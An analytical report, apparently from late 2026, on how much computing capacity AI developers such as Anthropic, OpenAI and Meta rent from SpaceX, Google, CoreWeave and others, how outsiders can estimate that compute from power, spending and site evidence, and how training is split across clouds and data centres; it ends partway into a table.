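| Announced | May 6, 2026 | June 5, 2026 |
| Capacity | All of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 | About 110,000 GPUs, probably 280,000 H100e |
| Full monthly price | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Full price starts | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Contract ends | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Value over the full term | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |
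| Early exit | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026 |

The exit terms for Google come from a passage of SpaceX's filing that forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reposted in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. Under the same passage, Google keeps ownership of its models and data.

These prices are high. If Google's chips are worth 280,000 H100e, it is paying about $4.50 per H100e for each hour:

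$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50.

In August 2025, customers who signed three-year contracts paid roughly $1.30 to $1.60, according to survey figures that Epoch AI uses. Rental prices rose by only about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI suggested in May that Anthropic might be paying a large premium too. Part of the premium is probably for speed, since Colossus 1 was already built, and part may be for the right to leave after 90 days.

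Google is also one of Anthropic's two main suppliers from 2025. It rents chips to Anthropic and rents other chips from SpaceX, which also rents chips to Anthropic. Google could use the SpaceX chips for DeepMind, its other products or its cloud customers, which in principle include Anthropic. If Google rented a SpaceX chip to Anthropic, the chip would belong to SpaceX, appear under Google's name in SpaceX's contracts, and run Anthropic's models. The price, dates and number of chips in the contract do not show which use Google has chosen.

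SpaceX's other customers include the developer Reflection AI, according to ICT Business. SpaceX also described in its prospectus a partnership with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, to create jointly owned models on SpaceX's computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion. A merger like this can change the name of the developer behind a training run even if the work stays on the same computers.

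The rentals soon became a large part of SpaceX's AI business, which also includes Grok and the social network X. That segment's revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second. New cloud contracts provided $1.6 billion of the second-quarter total. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter. At the full price, Anthropic's payments for that quarter would have been $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue.

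### Capacity in operation and capacity under contract

A contract's headline value covers what a developer may use over several years, so it can be a very poor guide to what the developer is using now. The SpaceX contracts with Anthropic and Google are worth about $75 billion if both run to the end, but SiliconANGLE reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in that quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. The figures probably differ because SpaceX counts only the period in which a customer cannot leave. Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so it is committed to about $3.75 billion at any time. Google was initially committed to about $5.5 billion, for October 2026 through March 2027. These commitments total about $9.3 billion, so other customers or terms must make up the rest of the $14.1 billion.

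Some later contracts are short from the start. Bavto reports that SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of cloud business in the first weeks of the third quarter, for a six-month period beginning in October. That is about $1.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic pays.

Meta's contracts show how long the delay can be. In 2025 it agreed to buy $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave by the end of 2031, $10 billion from Google over six years and $3 billion from Nebius over five. It also reportedly made a $20 billion deal with Oracle, which the companies have not confirmed. If the Oracle deal also lasts six years, the four together are worth $7–8 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025.

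Little of this was running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's chief executive said that Meta's capacity would come online in 2026. As a rough check, CoreWeave's accounts list only two customers that each provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first quarter. If Epoch AI is right that Meta was not one of them, Meta paid at most about $200 million that quarter. At that rate Meta would spend $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's yearly average.

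Anthropic's April 2026 agreements with Amazon and Google are for several gigawatts each, to be delivered over several years. Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of Trainium capacity online for Anthropic during 2026. OpenAI had estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in total at the end of 2025. Adding all the newly contracted capacity to Anthropic's existing fleet on the day of the announcement would have overstated its compute several times over.

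Revenue is better evidence that chips are operating than a signed contract, because cloud providers generally start charging when they hand over the machines. It does not prove use, however, because a tenant may pay for idle chips, and SpaceX charged both of its large customers reduced fees while it was bringing capacity into service. Gerut lists Google among the customers whose leases contributed to SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. This suggests that Google had some of its chips before October, but does not establish that SpaceX delivered all 110,000 on time.

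### Suppliers as of December 2026

The table lists the suppliers of four developers. The SpaceX entries come mainly from its filings and results. Most of the others come from company announcements and press reports collected by Epoch AI. Many of the capacity figures are a year older than the newest contracts.

| Developer | Supplier | Capacity in operation | Contracted or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
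| OpenAI | Microsoft | A main supplier; amount not public | Long-term contracts |
| | Oracle | About 1.02 million H100e at Abilene, if all eight buildings are running | Further Stargate capacity |
| | CoreWeave | Probably about 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 | Long-term contracts |
| | Google | Amount not public | Contract signed in 2025 |
| | Amazon | Amount not public | Contract signed in February 2026 |
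| Anthropic | Amazon | About 470,000 H100e in Indiana at the end of 2025, plus other sites | Several gigawatts, including a target of one gigawatt of Trainium in 2026 |
| | Google | TPUs and other chips; amount not public | Several gigawatts, plus planned TPU purchases |
| | SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Through May 2029, with 90 days' notice |
| | CoreWeave | Amount not public | Contract signed in April 2026 |
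| | Microsoft | Hosts Claude for Microsoft's customers | Not public |
| Meta | Its own fleet | About 1.72 million H100e at the end of 2025, shared with recommender systems | Hyperion |
| | CoreWeave | At most a third of the average contract rate in early 2026 | $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| | Google | Probably little at the end of 2025 | $10 billion over six years |
| | Oracle | Probably little at the end of 2025 | Reportedly $20 billion |
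| | Nebius | Probably little at the end of 2025 | $3 billion over five years |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | About 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after Anthropic's share | Expansion of Colossus 2 |
| | Outside clouds | Some; SpaceX reported higher cloud computing costs in early 2026 | Not public |

Google and CoreWeave each supply OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the name of the cloud provider does not identify the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least four suppliers, and no single supplier can see all of either developer's compute.

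SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, rents out hundreds of thousands of chips and still pays for cloud computing elsewhere, possibly because the machines it rents from others are in a better location or suit a different task. Subtracting what SpaceX rents out from what it owns therefore does not give SpaceXAI's total. Meta may end up in the same position, as Epoch AI expects it could begin selling some of its own capacity.

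### How quickly a site's user can change

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 became public on May 6, 2026, and SpaceX was due to charge the full price from July. The largest user of the site, which has about 300,000 H100e, therefore changed in roughly two months, while the owner, building and chips stayed the same.

The developer using Colossus 1 could change again almost as fast. SpaceX said in its prospectus that the arrangement lets it earn money from unused capacity while keeping the option to take that capacity back for its own projects. If either company gave notice on January 1, 2027, SpaceX could be training Grok there by April or have found another tenant.

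A site's expected user can also change before it opens, as with the second set of buildings at Abilene, which Microsoft took over. Large single-tenant campuses like Project Rainier probably change users less often once they are running, because the cloud provider planned the site around one customer's needs.

A data center's owner and users can change independently. In February 2026, ownership of Colossus 1 passed from xAI to SpaceX, but the same developers kept using it. In May, Anthropic began using it with no change of owner. A register of owners would have recorded only the February change. A register of users updated each December would have listed xAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, but it would have missed a tenant that arrived in January and left in November.

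## Estimating a developer's rented compute from public evidence

Outsiders have to estimate how many chips a developer rents from evidence of the electricity the chips draw, the rent the developer pays, and the sites that house them, all of which grow with the number of chips. Power and spending figures can cover all the chips a developer rents, whoever supplies them, while a count of chips at known sites includes only those that analysts have linked to the developer.

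### From electrical power to H100e

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of electrical power. Its year-end figures were 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025.

These figures could refer to the computing equipment alone (IT power) or to the whole building, which also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in distribution. The ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Epoch AI allows for values from 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which is what technology companies usually quote. If OpenAI meant the whole building, its total compute at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

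The model calculates IT power as

IT power = (disclosed power + rounding error) × definition factor × accuracy factor.

The definition factor is about 1 if OpenAI meant IT power and 1 ÷ PUE if it meant the whole building. The accuracy factor allows for errors in OpenAI's own figure. The median result for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291. Rounding could have moved each disclosed figure by up to 50 MW, which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 figure.

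The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. Epoch AI takes the power of a standard server, divides it by the number of AI chips inside, and adds 14% for other IT equipment.

| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1.00 | About 690 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | About 1,210 |

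A megawatt supports about 75% more computing capacity with GB200s than with H100s, so the estimate depends heavily on which chips OpenAI uses. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's overall sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. With a longer delay, more of the 2025 additions would be Hopper chips (H100s and H200s), and fewer would be from the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

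At the end of 2025, the model has about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. Treating all the Blackwell chips as GB200s gives

(1.48 × 1.00 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts ≈ 946 H100e per MW

1,950 MW × 946 H100e per MW ≈ 1.84 million H100e.

The full model's median is 1.74 million, about 6% lower. Most of the difference is probably due to Nvidia's older A100 chips, which this short version leaves out and which do less computing per watt.

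OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. By these estimates, each megawatt added provided about 710 H100e in 2024 and about 1,040 in 2025. Multiplying the 2025 power figure by the 2024 fleet's average H100e per megawatt would have given only 1.2 million H100e.

OpenAI's published series ends in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. With better chips, that would be roughly another fourfold increase in computing capacity.

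### From spending to H100e

The spending method divides what a developer pays by the price of renting one H100e for a year, which has 8,760 hours:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760).

Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, because it has no power figure for that date. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A full year's bill reflects the average size of the fleet during the year, so the first task is to estimate how fast Anthropic was spending on December 31. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, by a factor of 2.72 a year, the rate was

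$2.5 billion × ln(2.72) ÷ (1 − 1/2.72) ≈ $4.0 billion a year.

Epoch AI thinks spending probably grew faster later in 2025, which would make the rate at the start of that year lower. Its median estimate is $3.58 billion.

The price is harder to establish, because developers do not publish what they pay. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. On the other hand, its bill may include costs other than chips, which would raise the effective price. Epoch AI settles on a median of $1.95:

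$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,600 H100e.

The published median for Anthropic is 209,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the price. At the same spending, an hourly price of $2.52 per H100e gives about 162,000 H100e, and a price of $1.51 gives about 271,000. Using the full-year bill instead of the year-end spending rate gives 146,000, which is closer to Anthropic's average for 2024.

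### Counting chips at known sites

If an analyst can link a whole campus to one developer, the number of chips there gives a minimum for that developer's total. At Project Rainier in Indiana, Epoch AI estimates that the IT equipment had a capacity of more than 600 MW in late 2025. It puts the IT power of a Trainium2 chip at 871 watts. Each chip has a peak of 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.656 H100e. At exactly 600 MW, the calculation is

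600 MW ÷ 871 W ≈ 689,000 chips

689,000 × 0.656 ≈ 452,000 H100e.

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 470,000 H100e for the campus. The main weakness is the figure for power per chip, because Amazon has not published official specifications.

Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was using Trainium chips equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi campuses. This is a minimum for Anthropic's total compute, because the company also rented TPUs and Nvidia chips.

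Chip counts announced by companies can be more precise. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e in total. But announced counts do not always come with dates. Colossus 2 was to receive a second batch of 110,000 Blackwell chips (about 278,000 H100e), and SpaceX did not state exactly when those chips began operating. Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggests that the site still had only its first batch in January 2026, but Epoch AI still gives a one-in-three chance that some of the second batch was running at the end of 2025.

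The site method is less useful for OpenAI, whose compute in 2025 was less concentrated at its flagship Stargate sites.

### How far the methods agree for OpenAI

OpenAI is the best case for testing the power and spending methods because both kinds of evidence exist for two consecutive years. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

| Date | Power method (H100e) | Spending method (H100e) | Spending estimate relative to power estimate |
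|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 32% higher |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 6% lower |

The close match for 2025 is good evidence because the main inputs are independent. OpenAI disclosed its power, and journalists reported its spending. The 2024 estimates are further apart, although their intervals overlap, so the two methods differ more on OpenAI's growth than on its total compute in 2025. Its compute grew 4.5-fold that year by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed year-end power figures, while spending has to be converted from yearly totals.

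The two methods can agree even when both leave out the same compute. For example, OpenAI's power figures and its cloud bill probably both exclude the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models.

Comparisons between developers should use the same method for both where possible. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 41% as much compute as OpenAI if one applies the spending method to both. If one uses the power method for OpenAI, as Epoch AI does in its main estimates, the figure is 54%.

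### The conflict over Anthropic's compute

Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of 2025 was reportedly 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. This seems at first to conflict with the company's spending, because its reported cloud bill for the year was about 42% of OpenAI's.

The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI therefore treats it as less reliable than OpenAI's figures for itself, and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. If that affected the memo, Anthropic's true capacity was higher and the conflict is worse.

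Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations:

- Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, so that its chips were running by December but had cost little in 2025.
- Its chips may have been cheaper, because many were TPUs and Trainium chips.
- Its chips may have used more power for the same amount of computing.
- The power and spending figures may not cover the same things.

Differences in power efficiency explain very little. In Epoch AI's model, Anthropic's fleet provides about 865 H100e per MW, and the medians for OpenAI's fleet imply about 890. Trainium2 is much less efficient than Blackwell, but OpenAI also had many older chips.

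The other explanations are easier to test now that Anthropic has published a prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus came out on October 26, 2026, more than a month after Epoch AI published its model. OpenAI has no comparable public document yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the company to list next year.

Anthropic's prospectus lists compute and infrastructure expense, which was 160% of revenue in 2025 according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue of $4.585 billion, which implies an expense of about $7.3 billion. The Information's figure of $6.8 billion was only about 7% lower, so the press report of the bill was not the main problem.

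One can also reconstruct each quarter's expense from figures that Parekh, Sacra and Global Data Center Hub took from the prospectus and its first amendment.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.96 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion |

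Anthropic's spending grew quickly during 2025, with 40% of the year's expense falling in the last quarter. That share would have been about a third if its spending had grown at OpenAI's average rate. Interpolating between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 gives Anthropic an annual spending rate of about $12.7 billion on December 31. OpenAI's yearly totals imply a rate of about $24 billion on the same date, assuming steady growth. Anthropic was spending about half as much as OpenAI at the end of the year, rather than 42%.

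Cheaper chips could account for the rest. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, as in Epoch AI's model, it was paying about $1.22 per H100e-hour:

$12.7 billion ÷ (1.19 million × 8,760) ≈ $1.22.

The same calculation gives about $1.60 for OpenAI, so Anthropic would have paid about a quarter less. This is plausible. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's newest TPU costs 44% less to own and run per chip-hour than a GB200 with similar performance. That is Google's cost, not the price it charges Anthropic, but a difference that large means Google could easily offer a discount.

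The spending method can now also give an estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Three-year contracts on Nvidia chips cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and at those prices $12.7 billion a year would pay for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. That is somewhat below the power method's median but inside its interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The apparent conflict therefore came mostly from comparing a full year's bill with year-end capacity and ignoring the price of the chips. The remaining gap is small enough that either the memo or the assumed price could explain it.

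The quarterly figures are also consistent with the 2024 estimate. Extrapolating early 2025 growth back to the end of 2024 gives a spending rate of about $3.1 billion a year, or about 180,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour. This is 13% below Epoch AI's median and well inside its interval.

### Why spending is a weaker guide in 2026

The spending method needs a typical price, but in 2026 Anthropic began paying very different prices for different chips. It spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra adds that this compute cost more than usual and was the main reason Anthropic's margin fell. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that total compute costs rose to 58% of revenue.

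Estimates of a developer's compute depend heavily on the assumed price. If Anthropic had paid $1.40 per H100e-hour for all its compute in the third quarter, its spending would have covered about 3.2 million H100e. If the short-term compute instead cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, about what Google pays SpaceX, the total would fall to about 2.1 million. The actual prices are not public, so neither figure is a good estimate of Anthropic's compute, but the gap between them is nearly as large as Anthropic's entire fleet probably was at the end of 2025.

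Anthropic has also started leasing chips through a program called Anthropic Direct, under which other companies run them in dedicated facilities. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first of these facilities began operating in 2026, and that Anthropic expects more of its compute investment to be capital spending and leases. An analyst who counted only cloud bills would miss this capacity. The total for compute and infrastructure should cover more of it, but the cost of leased equipment may follow a different schedule from cloud rent.

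### What suppliers' filings reveal

Public companies often disclose when a single customer provides a large share of their revenue, commonly more than 10%, but they do not have to make the customer easy to identify. Epoch AI identified CoreWeave's largest customer as Microsoft by following it across two filings. This customer, listed as "Customer A", provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft had long been CoreWeave's dominant customer. OpenAI is likely the second customer because CoreWeave separately disclosed contracts with OpenAI worth $22 billion.

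The spending method can roughly estimate a customer's rented compute from its payments. If OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million in that quarter, or $1.6 billion a year, it was renting about 90,000 H100e at $2 an hour or 140,000 at $1.30. That was probably less than a tenth of OpenAI's fleet.

Disclosures like these are most informative when a small supplier has a large customer. A developer that spends $200 million a quarter accounts for about 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, but the same payment would be too small to stand out at Amazon or Google. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Google and Amazon, which have the largest deals with Anthropic, include them in their filings only within larger totals, while SpaceX, a smaller supplier, listed its Anthropic contract by name.

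In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia also disclosed that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself, so Epoch AI thinks Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI. Nvidia did not state whether the amount was more than 10% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to about 13% of all the computing capacity Nvidia had sold, so a share above 10% would not be surprising.

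SpaceX's prospectus covers the compute the company rents as well as the compute it rents out. Combined infrastructure and cloud computing costs in its AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. The increase includes network equipment and buildings, so only part of it went to outside clouds. SpaceX spent $1.176 billion on AI research and development in 2024, which limits how large its cloud bill could have been that year. Epoch AI concludes from these figures that SpaceX was probably paying outside clouds $1–2 billion a year in 2025. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for a full year.

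### Backlogs and commitments

A cloud provider's backlog is the value of the services that customers have ordered but not yet received. It shows who may use the provider's chips in future, and its split among customers can differ greatly from that of revenue. CoreWeave received 72% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, but by the third quarter of that year no customer accounted for more than 35% of its backlog, according to Alpha Spread. The largest customer share of the backlog had been 85% at the start of the year. The backlog reached $104 billion in August 2026, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026).

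To convert a backlog into a developer's compute, an analyst needs to know the developer's share of it, the delivery dates and the price per H100e-hour. Even if Microsoft or Oracle, two of OpenAI's main suppliers, disclosed exactly how much of its backlog came from OpenAI, that figure alone would not show how many chips OpenAI was using at the time.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the customer's side of the same contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over periods ending between 2033 and 2036. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029 in a series of deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates those deals from May to October 2026. Zinner reports that the payments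 to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December.

In May, SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month. An analyst who still relied on that figure in December would miss about 60% of the expected payments.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Forlini gives $542–567 billion and Parekh about $800 billion, while Rijo reports $895.4 billion from the amended filing. Global Data Center Hub explains that the original prospectus left the total blank and that its measures overlap, so adding them up counts some commitments twice. The amended figure also includes agreements that Anthropic signed later.

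The payments due soonest are more useful for estimating compute. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That is almost 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter. It suggests that Anthropic's compute will keep growing quickly in 2027, although some of the money may pay for facilities that are not yet running.

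### What the estimates leave out

All three methods estimate how much compute a developer has available, but none can show which models it trained. A fleet of 1.19 million H100e running for a year at a quarter of its peak rate would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations. A developer could use all of this for one training run, for about 1,900 runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or for no large training runs. Anthropic has said that outsiders usually overestimate its training compute.

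Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Final training runs are only part of research and development, so this split gives only an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on them.

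The estimates are also of little use for telling when training took place. OpenAI's power figures are for the end of each year, and Anthropic's expenses cover whole quarters. A training run can start and finish between two year-end figures without showing up in either. A jump in quarterly spending could come from a training run, a popular new product or a rise in rental prices.

These estimates also do not show how many chips are idle. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to a developer and does not estimate how much of it the developer uses. This is a problem for the spending method when contracts set minimum payments. Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon the agreed minimum "regardless of actual usage", as Zinner quotes from the prospectus, so an idle chip can cost as much as a busy one. Power figures have the same weakness because they give the maximum the equipment can draw,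 not the electricity it consumed.

Estimates based on public evidence may entirely miss a developer that discloses nothing. OpenAI is relatively easy to study because it published its power capacity, and Anthropic because journalists obtained its spending figures and it then filed a prospectus. A private developer that rents from several large clouds may have no published power figure, no reported bill and no campus that an analyst can link to it.

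A supplier's disclosure sometimes provides part of the missing evidence. Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, has a contract with SpaceX worth $150 million a month. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 46,000 H100e. If Reflection AI had signed the same contract with Amazon, Amazon would probably have reported the payments only as part of its cloud revenue.

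## Counting one developer's compute across several clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from at least four suppliers, so measuring either developer's compute means adding up figures from several companies. How hard this is depends on how the developer divides its work. The phrase "multi-cloud training" can mean any of three things:

- A developer trains different models on different clouds.
- It carries out different stages of one model on different clouds. For example, it might do pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of data) on one cloud and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) on another.
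- It spreads one synchronized run, in which all the chips update the same model together, over several sites or providers.

If a developer trains each model entirely on one cloud, that cloud's provider could in principle measure the model's training compute on its own. No single provider can measure the total if the developer splits a model's training stages or a single run among several providers.

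### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI trains on at least two companies' clouds. It wrote that it trains frontier models on Oracle's Abilene site and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, and that it has trained multiple models with the networking protocol that both use. It did not say which models it trained at which site, so it could be training separate models at each site or running separate stages of one model.

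Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, matching each workload to the chips that suit it best. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would train and serve Claude on up to a million TPUs, and Amazon describes up to 5 gigawatts of capacity "to train and power" Anthropic's models. Anthropic called Amazon its primary training partner in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025). These statements are good evidence that Anthropic trains on more than one cloud, but none of them links a particular model or stage to a provider.

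Splitting a model's training across clouds by stage is technically easy, because each stage produces a finished file that the next one starts from. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would move it to another cloud in about 27 minutes. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists five kinds of work that training now includes: pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company allocates such work among its Fairwater sites as capacity allows.

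Developers can even split a reinforcement learning run across clouds. Many machines generate answers, a program scores them, and a smaller group of machines uses the scores to update the model's weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that the machines generating answers can often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't need a fast connection. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run used more than 800 machines, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the weights.

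Given how easy it is, developers with several suppliers probably do split models by stage. The public statements do not confirm it.

### Why a synchronized run usually stays on one network

A synchronized run is much harder to divide. In data parallelism, the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Each group then calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update before any of them starts on the next batch, so one slow link delays every other chip.

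The gradients are as large as the model. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging them at a typical home upload speed of 0.06 Gbps would take about eight days per update for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights. The whole training run would take 5,000 years.

A large model also has to be divided among many chips, which creates more traffic. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Chips that share the work inside a layer exchange data so often that Meta kept them within one zone of a building. Successive groups of layers could sit in different zones. Only data parallelism ran between buildings, so just 11.3% of the traffic left a building.

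Mixing different chips adds another difficulty. *MemX* (2026) compares chips from two vendors whose advertised peak speeds differ by a factor of only 1.17. In real training, one was about 1.9 times as fast as the other, mainly because its software was better. A developer that divided the work according to advertised speed would leave the faster chips waiting. Mixed chips can work well together with enough engineering. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, but their models had only 7 to 8 billion weights.

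Developers have also had little need to involve a second provider. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could by itself complete 23 training runs a month as large as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

### Training across several data centres

The largest runs nevertheless no longer fit in a single building. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that clusters of this size are spreading over several data centres because one site cannot supply enough electricity and cooling.

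Google was early to train models across several sites. Lockwood writes in *Multicluster training* that it trained the first Gemini models this way, with a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs and data parallelism between the groups. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to train across several campuses. According to Lockwood, OpenAI has since confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings.

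Microsoft has gone furthest in building sites that can work together on one job. It connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre, and its wider AI network can carry up to 400,000 Gbps. In late 2025 Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said that nobody had "really run into" the problem of training across regions yet. Gemini looks like a counterexample, although Google's sites may have been closer together. Microsoft did not name a finished model that it or OpenAI had trained across both Fairwater sites.

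At Google, Meta and Fairwater, one company runs all the sites and the network between them. That company could still measure the whole run if a reporting rule covered all its sites together. A rule that applied to each data centre separately would miss part of the run, even with a single provider.

### Exchanging data less often

Methods that need much less communication could let a run spread more widely. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each of M groups of chips, called learners, starts with the same weights, θ(old), and trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Learner m ends up with new weights, θ(m). The system then averages the changes:

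Δ = (1/M) × Σ [θ(old) − θ(m)], summed over all M learners.

A second optimization algorithm treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to calculate the next shared weights, which every learner receives. Since the learners communicate once every H steps, they send about 1/H as much data as they would if they communicated at every step. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss in performance.

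A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times to avoid a spike in traffic. The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also lets learners train without waiting for each other. A central program combines updates from whichever learners are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. The paper reports that in a simulated eight-site setup, this method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training.

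The resulting models seem to be about as good as conventionally trained ones, at least at small scale. The team's 5-billion-weight model, trained with eight learners, averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% with conventional training. The method also worked with two generations of TPU in one run. Epoch AI is less optimistic about earlier versions, citing results in which going from one learner to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Average test scores are a coarse measure and could hide some of that loss.

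Google's main motive is reliability. When its researchers simulated frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, eight decoupled learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed chips and continue. Large developers may therefore adopt loosely connected training for reasons unrelated to regulation. Meta has held back from such training. For jobs that span multiple buildings, it considers only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because other methods would make debugging harder for its researchers.

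The table lists the largest or most relevant runs of each type known as of 2026, including some that developers carried out earlier.

| Run | Scale | Connection |
|---|---|---|
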